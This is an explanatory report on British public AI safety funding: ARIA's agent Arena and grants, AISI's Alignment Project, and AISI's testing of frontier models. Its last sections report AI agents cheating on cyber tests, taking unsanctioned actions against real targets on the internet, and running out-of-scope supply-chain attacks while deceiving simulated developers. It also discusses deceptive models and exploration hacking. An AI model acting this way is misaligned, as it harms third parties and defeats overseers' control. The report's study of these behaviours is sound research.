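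ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a builder for the Arena, proposed a digital competition first, with simulations and robots to follow. The plan has since become more ambitious. ARIA's Arena page, *Scaling Trust*, describes a physical space in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it. In March ARIA hoped to launch in October 2026, but the Arena is now due to open in early 2027.

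The new design should expose problems that a purely digital test would miss, such as a false report that a machine has finished a job. But it will probably make the scores harder to interpret. An agent's profit in a shared economy depends on which other agents take part, and ARIA cannot easily rerun a season with real customers to check whether the winner was lucky.

Under the original rules, ARIA would set aside £250,000 for prizes each quarter and £1 million for the winner of each season. With quarterly seasons, £8 million would last a little over six seasons. Winners would have to open-source their agents before collecting the money. That rule would spread good designs, but a frontier company is unlikely to publish a valuable model for £1 million, so the strongest agents may never enter.

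ARIA also plans an independent committee to give opinions on safety, including on challenges that might teach agents dangerous skills. This is a sensible precaution for a competition that rewards agents for getting better at business and red teams for getting better at manipulating those agents. But ARIA still decides which challenges to run, so the committee cannot veto one.

### The funded projects

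Before choosing its first teams, ARIA paid for 14 short studies between December 2025 and February 2026 (all listed on a separate page, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*). Three of the study leaders, Martin Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro, now lead or co-lead three of the seven tooling projects. ARIA could see their work before it committed larger sums, but newcomers may reasonably wonder whether they had an equal chance.

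Marro's study produced the clearest result so far. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, he reports that two AI agents could negotiate a useful contract and enforce it by writing it as a smart contract, a blockchain program that makes payments automatically when agreed conditions are met. Marro says that this enforcement "cannot be undermined", which is too strong, because the program may contain a mistake and depends on outside reports for anything that happens off the blockchain, such as a delivery of hinges. He gives no figures for how often the agents succeeded or how they fared against an opponent who tried to cheat.

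His new project, Dovetail, automatically designs rules for how agents interact. He wants to move from pairs of agents to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000, and from contracts to whole systems of collaboration. Larger groups bring new problems because some members can form a coalition against the rest.

Amanda Prorok of the University of Cambridge leads a team that, according to ARIA, is embedding watermarks in the way robots move. Roughly speaking, an observer could use the watermark to check which control program a robot is running, without relying on the robot's own report. A warehouse could confirm this way that a visiting robot runs software it has approved. The watermark would have to remain detectable despite worn motors and uneven floors, and attackers must not be able to copy it. Matta, a company working on a related problem, will give other teams data from autonomous manufacturing.

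Some of the theoretical work is on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. This is similar to the work on proofs in Safeguarded AI, but here a stranger's agent would check the proof. ARIA has not published results from any of the projects in the first cohort.

### Opportunity seeds

ARIA calls its seed grants for speculative ideas "opportunity seeds". Its page for the whole *Trust Everything, Everywhere* space lists 15 from the portfolio of Nora Ammann, whom it now describes as the former director of Safeguarded AI. Several are quite close to alignment research. Francis Rhys Ward has finished a project on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned when a false answer would satisfy people just as well. Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus is applying singular learning theory, a branch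 of mathematics that describes how models learn, to the safety of AI agents. The forecasting organisation Metaculus has a project on calculating risks.

ARIA's June 2026 call, *Opportunity seeds* (2026), offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for up to three years, and ARIA expected to make about ten awards. The call excluded work that fits squarely within Scaling Trust, such as automated negotiation. It instead suggested questions such as whether the time a molecule takes to fold could serve as an unalterable delay in a security system, or whether quantum states in a coating could prove that somebody had broken in.

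Dividing the subject this way keeps ARIA from paying twice for the same work. It also means that much of the new seed money will go to chemistry, materials and physical security, so counting all of it as AI safety spending would be misleading.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026, ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy that funds unconventional research, and Google.org is Google's charitable arm. The partners have not published how much each is contributing, so the British taxpayers' share is not publicly known. The Alignment Project also combines public and company money.

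Schmidt Sciences runs the call, but the funders consider the applications jointly. One or more of them pay for each successful project and may attach their own conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists two grant sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, both for one or two years. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply by 8 August, and companies could take part but not lead.

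Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes four priorities:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents behave, including how new capabilities emerge and how networks fail
- tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor large groups of agents already in use and limit the harm they do together

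The funders also ask whether a failure of the market, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely. This is the additionality test again, and it is sensible for a call that a frontier company is helping to fund. But it does not show that the call itself depended on ARIA. Google DeepMind says existing safety models cannot keep up with multi-agent systems, so it has its own reason to fund this research, and it could easily afford $10 million without ARIA. ARIA's involvement is easier to justify if it leads to projects that Google would not have chosen, and it would be easier to tell whether it does if the partners published who paid for what.

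The call is arguably closer to AI safety than Scaling Trust, Obadia's programme, which mostly tries to make individual deals secure. Even when each deal is secure, many deals together can still produce a market crash or a cartel.

### Whether this needs a public agency

Open security tools are a public good, and a company that built a secure way for any two agents to deal with each other would also lose the fees it could have charged for running a platform where they meet. ARIA requires its tooling and theory teams to release their software under permissive open-source licences, so that anyone can build on it. Delaney and colleagues' count of papers from companies also suggested that the subject was neglected.

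ARIA also argues in its thesis that no AI laboratory or profit-making organisation could run a neutral Arena. Companies can run arenas, since ARIA's tender lists several, including one by Andon Labs in which agents bargain and collude in a shared economy. ARIA then hired Andon Labs to help build ARIA's Arena. The stronger argument is that a laboratory should not judge a contest between its own agents and its rivals'.

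The main doubt about the programme is that the industry is already developing its own tools and standards for agents. The tender specifies connections that use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced as a common way for AI models to use outside tools. Kim notes in *Google DeepMind Offers $10M for Multi-Agent AI Safety Research* (2026) that Microsoft released version 1.0 of its Agent Framework in April 2026. Ethereum developers are drafting standards too. One proposal, *ERC-8240*, would record facts such as how many jobs an agent had done and how many had succeeded, and leave users to judge whether to trust the agent.

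These efforts overlap with ARIA's only in part. A common format lets two agents exchange messages, but it does not hide a price limit or prove that a robot did its job. ARIA has said that the Arena will not impose a single protocol, so it can test agents that use whatever protocols the companies adopt. That seems the right choice, because a £49.8 million programme is too small to dictate standards to Google and Microsoft.

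This does leave ARIA dependent on those companies to build its tools into their products. They are most likely to do so if customers ask for it, as customers will if they see well-known agents give away secrets or lose money in the Arena. ARIA could therefore itself enter agents built on the leading commercial models, as part of the baseline it already plans to provide, and publish the results.

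## The Alignment Project: a government fund with company and foundation money

AISI opened the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025. The fund started with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. Grants are normally between £50,000 and £1 million, and researchers may also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's scientists.

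Unlike ARIA's main programmes, the fund takes money directly from frontier companies. This partly addresses the complaint that taxpayers should not have to pay to make private products safe, but it also means that companies help fund research on their own products.

Even the original sum was fairly large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and Transformer's own main funder, had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. A short forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, rated the sum less highly and guessed that it was below Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety. Both estimates could be right, because technical alignment is only one part of AI safety.

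### Who pays

The UK government announcement *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named the founding backers in July 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders joined in February 2026.

| Kind of backer | Names | Amounts announced |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA | No separate figures |
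| Foreign public bodies and research institutes | Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); Australian AI Safety Institute | C$1 million from Canada (about £550,000) |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from AWS |
| Foundations and private investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | No separate figures |

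The amounts in the table add up to about £11 million. AISI does not break down the rest in its announcements or specify whether the £27 million includes the computing credits. Readers therefore cannot work out from the announcements how much the British taxpayer has contributed, or how much of that came through ARIA.

The backers do not simply give AISI their money to spend. The Government of Canada (2025) announced its C$1 million as a contribution to the Alignment Project, but the money supports Canadian researchers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that it funds four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so Canada would have to add money or extend only some of them. CIFAR counts the four among the 16 projects in its own AI safety programme.

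The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared application process. A researcher applies once, and one or more backers sign the funding agreement, sometimes on their own terms. This is convenient for applicants and lets small funders use AISI's expertise. It also makes the headline total a poor guide to how much money AISI controls.

Companies can also apply. Universities and non-profits usually receive grants, whereas a start-up may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. Venture capital suits safety research that a company can sell, such as software for monitoring AI agents, but is unlikely to fund work on proving theorems.

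### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *How to apply* and the accompanying UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out the process for the first round:

1. By 10 September 2025, applicants submitted a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget.
2. AISI checked that they were eligible. Its researchers then judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five.
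3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, for three or four weeks to improve the plan and the budget.
4. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications. Each backer could also score them by its own criteria.
5. A selection board made the final decisions.
6. Successful applicants signed an agreement and were supposed to start within about two weeks. The funders pay monthly in arrears as projects meet their milestones.

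According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those won a grant, so the overall success rate was at most 7.5 per cent. Most applications failed at the first stage, where they were judged on about 1,200 words.

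The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. If the total includes £5 million of computing credits, the average cash grant is closer to £370,000. Individual awards vary widely, and a Canadian project gets about £90,000 for its first year. Without the money that arrived later, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects at the £450,000 average.

AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If it kept to that timetable, its researchers had one week after the deadline to judge up to 960,000 words of proposals. The fund wanted people from fields that had never worked on alignment, who are the most likely to describe a good idea in unfamiliar terms. Hurried reviewers could easily have missed some of these ideas, and unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback.

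Applicants got more help in the second stage, when research sponsors worked with them to improve their proposals, as an ARIA programme director might. The sponsors could not then vote for those proposals. This is a sensible compromise between ARIA's method and ordinary peer review, because newcomers get help from somebody who knows the field, while other people decide whether to fund them.

The grants are short for basic research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. A university can take six months to hire a researcher. AISI said applicants could allow time for recruitment, but the shortest grants still favour teams that already have the right staff.

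### The two research questions

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the problem of "control", which is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the problem of "alignment", which is how to build systems that do not attempt such actions.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. A control researcher assumes the agent might try to steal data, and so limits its permissions or has a second, more trusted model inspect its commands. An alignment researcher tries to train the agent so that it wouldn't steal data even if it could. Control is useful because it can work even when alignment has failed. But a much more capable agent may get around these safeguards, so control seems more like a temporary measure than a permanent solution.

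The agenda covers complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and several other fields because AISI's alignment team thought it could split the problem into pieces. In a 2025 post about its strategy, the team proposed starting with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team would sketch the argument, find the gaps and turn each one into a well-defined problem. It could then pay specialists to solve these problems, even if they knew little about the rest of the argument.

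The team's main example is debate, the method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A developer who relied on debate to train an honest system would have to defend four claims:

- training has taught the system to play the debate game well
- the game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well
- the system will behave similarly once people start using it
- it is safe enough for the system to be right most of the time

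Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is relevant to the second claim. A dishonest debater may be able to produce a long argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The argument is probably wrong, but an honest opponent cannot point to a step that looks suspicious. In the worst cases, refuting such an argument takes exponentially more time than inventing it. Complexity theorists can try to design debate rules that remove this advantage.

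Economists and game theorists study what people or programs will do when each responds to the others' incentives. Their methods can show whether honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but not that training will lead a model to adopt it. A model could avoid trying certain behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it, a problem known as exploration hacking. This is one reason the fund also supports learning theory, which studies what training produces.

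Cognitive scientists are useful because the judges are human. People make predictable mistakes, and a capable debater could steer the argument towards those mistakes. The team wants rules that still work when people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, which requires fairly good evidence about how people make mistakes.

The fourth claim is harder than it sounds because standard learning theory treats errors as random, and a deceptive system's errors may not be. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. If its ten mistakes are random, they will probably miss the ten questions where a mistake would be most dangerous. If the system can choose which questions to get wrong, it can make all ten mistakes on those questions, so a guarantee of high average accuracy may offer little protection against a system that is deliberately deceptive.

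The team looked for "asymptotic guarantees" because it thought full formal verification might be too hard and tests on current models might be too weak. These guarantees show that a training method would produce the desired behaviour given enough good data, training time and model capacity. Experiments would then have to show that real training comes close enough. This plan is more modest than Dalrymple's original one for Safeguarded AI, which hoped to prove that an AI system is safe, but it applies to general-purpose models. As with the estimates Bengio proposed for Safeguarded AI, nobody knows in advance how much is "enough".

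The approach is attractive to a public funder. The team said that existing open problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment, and that most of the problems did not depend on each other. UK AISI also chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. A grant adds more safety research when it brings in an economist who would otherwise have studied auctions than when it funds a safety researcher who would have done the same work with somebody else's money.

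But the pieces may not separate as neatly as the plan requires. One commenter on the team's post did not expect debate to work, though he thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. He was doubtful about vague ideas such as "systematic human error". Defining this precisely may require describing everything people get wrong, which is nearly as hard as the original problem. If so, specialists could prove theorems about a simplified version of human error without addressing the real one.

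The *Notes* post called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical". Much of it is theoretical, but it also has practical parts. For instance, UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, and tests of models that may be trying to deceive the tester.

### Three projects

AISI's announcement highlighted three projects to show the range of the first round. It described what the researchers planned to do, so it is evidence of the kinds of research the fund supports but not yet of the results.

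The first belongs to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which should help people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. One of the project's two parts tracks where information on the web came from and how reliable it is. An ordinary language model learns from facts, opinions and manipulative arguments alike, and may learn harmful behaviour along with the knowledge. Labelling the sources should help Scientist AI learn that somebody made a claim without learning to make it too.

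In the other part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, since a checker with no plans of its own should have less reason to deceive anyone. The weakness is that two components trained together might come to use words in ways that people misread, so LawZero would have to show that the written reasoning determines the answer. UK AISI makes a strong claim for a project at the start of its grant, saying that the work "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems".

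Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the second project. Both are economists who study mechanism design and information design, or how rules and access to information affect what people do. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates.

They will also study "memory design". Developers can choose what an AI system remembers, which employers and governments cannot do with people. For example, a tester could give a system the same chance to cheat 1,000 times and erase its memory after each attempt. The system would not be able to tell whether it was facing the first test, the last one or a real situation. If it cared about the consequences of getting caught, this uncertainty might make it behave. However, erasing memories could also stop a system from learning from its mistakes, so a theory of when to do it would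 be useful.

This project probably best illustrates what the fund hoped to achieve. Bergemann and Morris bring well-developed methods from another field, and the question is new enough that those methods might produce results quickly. The main risk is that their models will assume an AI system has stable preferences and pursues them consistently, which may not be true of language models.

The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can score equally well in training but make the model behave differently afterwards. Predicting which settings today's optimisers will reach is hard. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If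 the method works on large models, developers could calculate which kinds of settings are likely and perhaps make the safer kinds more likely.

The researchers will test the method at a meaningful scale. They will also check whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a model that relate words to each other, makes training faster and improves performance. This would be commercially valuable even if it didn't make models safer, so the project again raises the objection that safety research can speed up capabilities. Several of the fund's backers would be well placed to benefit. The safety gain depends on also finding out how safe solutions differ mathematically from unsafe ones. Without that, a developer could predict the result of training but wouldn't know which result to aim for.

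All three of these projects are led from North America. Their funding differs from ARIA's awards to American firms, though critics of those awards might object to it too. The fund is openly international, foreign backers supply part of the money, and AISI has not said which backers pay for which project.

Some other projects tackle smaller questions. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. These matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, because even a one-in-a-million failure would happen every day. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million tests with no failures. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for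 rare events, which could reduce that number.

At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. John Duchi leads a team, including Van Roy, studying what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

### Whether company money compromises the research

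OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the announced total. The company says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects, and only allows the fund to support more proposals that experts have already approved. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the money.

The timing supports OpenAI's account. AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, when many proposals had already been reviewed, so it would have been difficult for OpenAI to shape the applications. AISI's panel and selection board also separate any company from the final decision, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage.

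OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI, though. Anthropic and AWS had been backers since the launch, and the rules let every backer score applications by its own criteria. This is understandable, since Canada would hardly have joined if it could not choose Canadian projects. But it makes the formal protection weaker than OpenAI's statement suggests, because whether a company stays out of the selection depends partly on the company.

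Interests also overlap on the advisory board. Bengio is a member, and LawZero, the laboratory he founded, won a grant. Of the other members, Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, and UK AISI lists Sydney Levine as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but the published process gives them no vote on individual grants. ARIA's board has similar ties, which are hard to avoid in this field. Even so, when AISI's announcement presented LawZero's project as an example of the fund's work, it didn't mention that Bengio advises the fund. AISI should have disclosed this and explained who stepped aside from which decisions.

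Companies can influence a field by paying for the parts of it they find useful, which is probably a greater danger than direct interference with a grant. Both of the fund's questions concern how to make powerful AI systems safe, not whether companies should build them yet. AISI said non-technical proposals could qualify if they fitted its priorities, but a study of how well OpenAI keeps its safety promises, for example, would fit them less easily than a theorem about debate. The companies need not have arranged this focus, since AISI's alignment team wanted technical answers anyway. But the fund cannot replace research that is independent of the companies in both funding and choice of subject.

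Access to frontier models is a more practical problem. OpenAI argues that frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and large amounts of compute, while outsiders can explore ideas that might not fit any company's plans. The companies do have the models and compute, but dividing the work this way leaves them to test outsiders' ideas on their own models and decide what to publish about the results. Cloud credits help only a little. Researchers can use them to train small models or rent access to large ones, but renting a model does not normally let them examine its internal numbers.

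Transformer reported that Anthropic, like AWS, would supply compute. A researcher who depends on a company for compute credits may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it, even without pressure from the company. AISI's publication rules do not fully remove this worry, because any restrictions will depend on the source of the funding and the type of project, and AISI advises researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers should have a guaranteed right to publish, with a narrow exception for information that would be dangerous to release.

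The rules on intellectual property are better. Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. In principle, this lets AISI offer a useful safety method to every frontier company, including those that paid nothing. The companies that did pay may also get the results for free, which would make their contributions look slightly less charitable. On balance, the arrangement is good because it makes adoption easier.

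It would be worse if the companies contributed nothing. They create much of the risk, and £5.6 million is trivial for OpenAI, which has billions of dollars in annual revenue. A compulsory levy would raise money without giving any company a say or a reason to expect thanks, but AISI has no power to impose one. AISI could more easily publish how much each backer gave, which projects it paid for, and whether it used its own scoring. Outsiders could then judge the fund's independence without relying on assurances from its managers or backers.

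### The second round

When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it and the government said that a second round would open that summer. The page on research priorities repeated this in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

The notice gives no reason. It also does not mention that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, and the team that ran the fund have since left to start a laboratory called Resolution.

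Applicants looking for an alternative were told to watch AISI's grants page. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Grants* still described two older schemes, neither of which is a successor to the Alignment Project. One was a fund for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts and grants, gives its closing date as 1 August 2025. The other was a programme on risks to society that had already chosen its 20 projects.

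The delay matters more for this fund than it would for an established one. AISI set out to persuade mathematicians, economists and psychologists to change subject, and many of them have grants of two years at most. A young researcher who spends a year learning about alignment needs some reason to expect money for the next project. Otherwise, returning to complexity theory is safer, because universities offer permanent jobs in it. The first round could still produce good papers, but a lasting community of researchers will be much harder to build if nobody knows when the next round will open.

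AISI also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their ideas and try again. The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded had spent weeks improving their proposals with AISI's researchers. Funding all of them at the average of £450,000 would cost about £18 million. Some of the proposals presumably deserved to be rejected, and others will have gone out of date as models improved. But a backer wanting to fund alignment research quickly could start with the best of them, which would take far less work than reading another 800 applications.

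## The AI Security Institute's own research and its access to company models

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers, but AISI also employs its own scientists. They are best known for testing the most capable AI models, often before their release. Only the companies can supply those models, and they do so voluntarily. In September 2026 it became clear that the White House could also interfere with AISI's access.

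### From taskforce to security institute

When the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked it to test advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safe, and help companies, governments, academics and the public share information. The department said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

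By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had taken on 23 researchers and begun testing unreleased models, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Its technical team passed 30 people that May and later grew to more than 100. The institute drew its leaders from both government and the companies whose models it tests. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until Henry de Zoete took over, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, once led a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

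The taskforce's £100 million was initial funding rather than an annual budget. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report from October 2026, describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading models. That month's Budget added £120 million.

Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and promised closer ties with military scientists and the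 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security.

Kyle's "always" is doubtful, because the founding document listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects of the institute's first tests. The remit did become narrower on paper, but the change was smaller in practice. AISI published a study of how voters use chatbots in September 2025, and its experiments on how AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science* that December. Kyle also kept within the remit the possibility that models might become dangerous without a criminal or hostile state directing them.

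### What a government laboratory can do that a grant cannot

A university researcher with a grant usually gets a new model when everyone else does, with the company's safeguards in place. AISI can get it earlier and with some of the safeguards switched off, so it can find problems while the company can still fix them easily.

AISI can also use classified information to interpret its results. If a model gives a plausible answer to a question about a chemical weapon, for example, a tester has to know which details matter to judge whether the answer would help someone. The government will not give a university a list of those details, but AISI's staff can ask military scientists.

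AISI can also get its results to people who can act on them. It consulted the NCSC when designing its harder hacking tests. When two OpenAI models passed the hardest one in December 2026, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, used the result to press organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh admitted that his advice was not new, but companies are more likely to follow it when it comes from the national authority than from an academic paper.

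The founding document also suggested that the institute could act as a trusted go-between for AI companies. Competition law and trade secrets limit what these companies can tell each other, so a government body might pass on a warning that one company could not give another directly.

Much of AISI's other research needs none of these advantages. In October 2026, for example, it published a study of biological AI models that anyone can download, which tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes such models safer. The method worked and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but further training could undo it. The study is useful, but a good university group could have done it with a grant. The department's rule that AISI should do what others cannot or will not do justifies the tests of unreleased models better than it justifies work like this.

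### How a test runs

A test begins when a company agrees to share a model. For risky tests, the company may ask for precautions. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers of its GPT-6 Astra model.

AISI often wants to test a model without the filters that block dangerous requests, because criminals may find a way round them. These tests measure what the model can do at its most dangerous. Other tests leave the safeguards on and measure how long skilled people take to defeat them. A headline about what an unprotected model did can easily mislead people who use the protected version.

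At first, AISI relied heavily on written questions that a computer could mark. It now also gives models software tools and long tasks inside simulated computer networks. Testers repeat each task several times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit affects the result a good deal, because a model that fails with a low limit may succeed with a higher one.

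Afterwards the testers study the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step, because the model may have succeeded by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in every one of its tests of cyber capability.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can then strengthen the safeguards before release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The developer decides whether to make these changes. AISI may also publish a summary, sometimes only after the model's release. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the release began on 3 September 2026 and published its most worrying results on 28 September.

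### The simulated network attacks

AISI's best-known hacking test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

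Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps each. In those failures, it got only slightly further than the older model. It did better overall mainly because it sometimes got past the obstacles in the second half.

AISI tested a newer version the next month, and it completed 6 attacks in 10 attempts, as quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, which makes luck a less likely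 explanation.

| Simulated network | Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
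| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with network access that a real attacker would have to obtain. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview's results were still improving, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but did not claim to know how it would perform against well-defended ones.

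AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Its staff predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, showed they were wrong. Both models solved it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards off.

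A mistake by AISI made this easier. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models started with more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, although they had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the result still shows a large difference between models, but it is weaker evidence that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. Haigh added that the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection by a competent security team.

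AISI's larger problem is that its tests stop being useful. Once every new model passes a test, AISI can no longer use it to tell which model is the most dangerous, and a replacement that takes five months to build may be out of date by the time it is ready.

### Models that attack without instructions

The network tests measure whether a model can attack when told to. AISI also studies whether models attack things they were supposed to leave alone, and it learned about this from a bad experience in July 2026.

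On 28 July the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of it and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", and argued that it exists to uncover such behaviour. That is fair, but it was meant to do so inside a closed environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer, and evidently a public laboratory that removes safeguards from dangerous models can have them too. AISI has since tightened its security.

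AISI ran its next study of the problem without using the internet. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire outside world, so the model under test receives realistic replies but its actions have no real effect. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the set-up. The testers asked each model to complete a cyber evaluation and checked whether it attacked targets outside the permitted area. They were particularly interested in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

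GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During the attacks, Astra deceived the simulated developers who maintained the software. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

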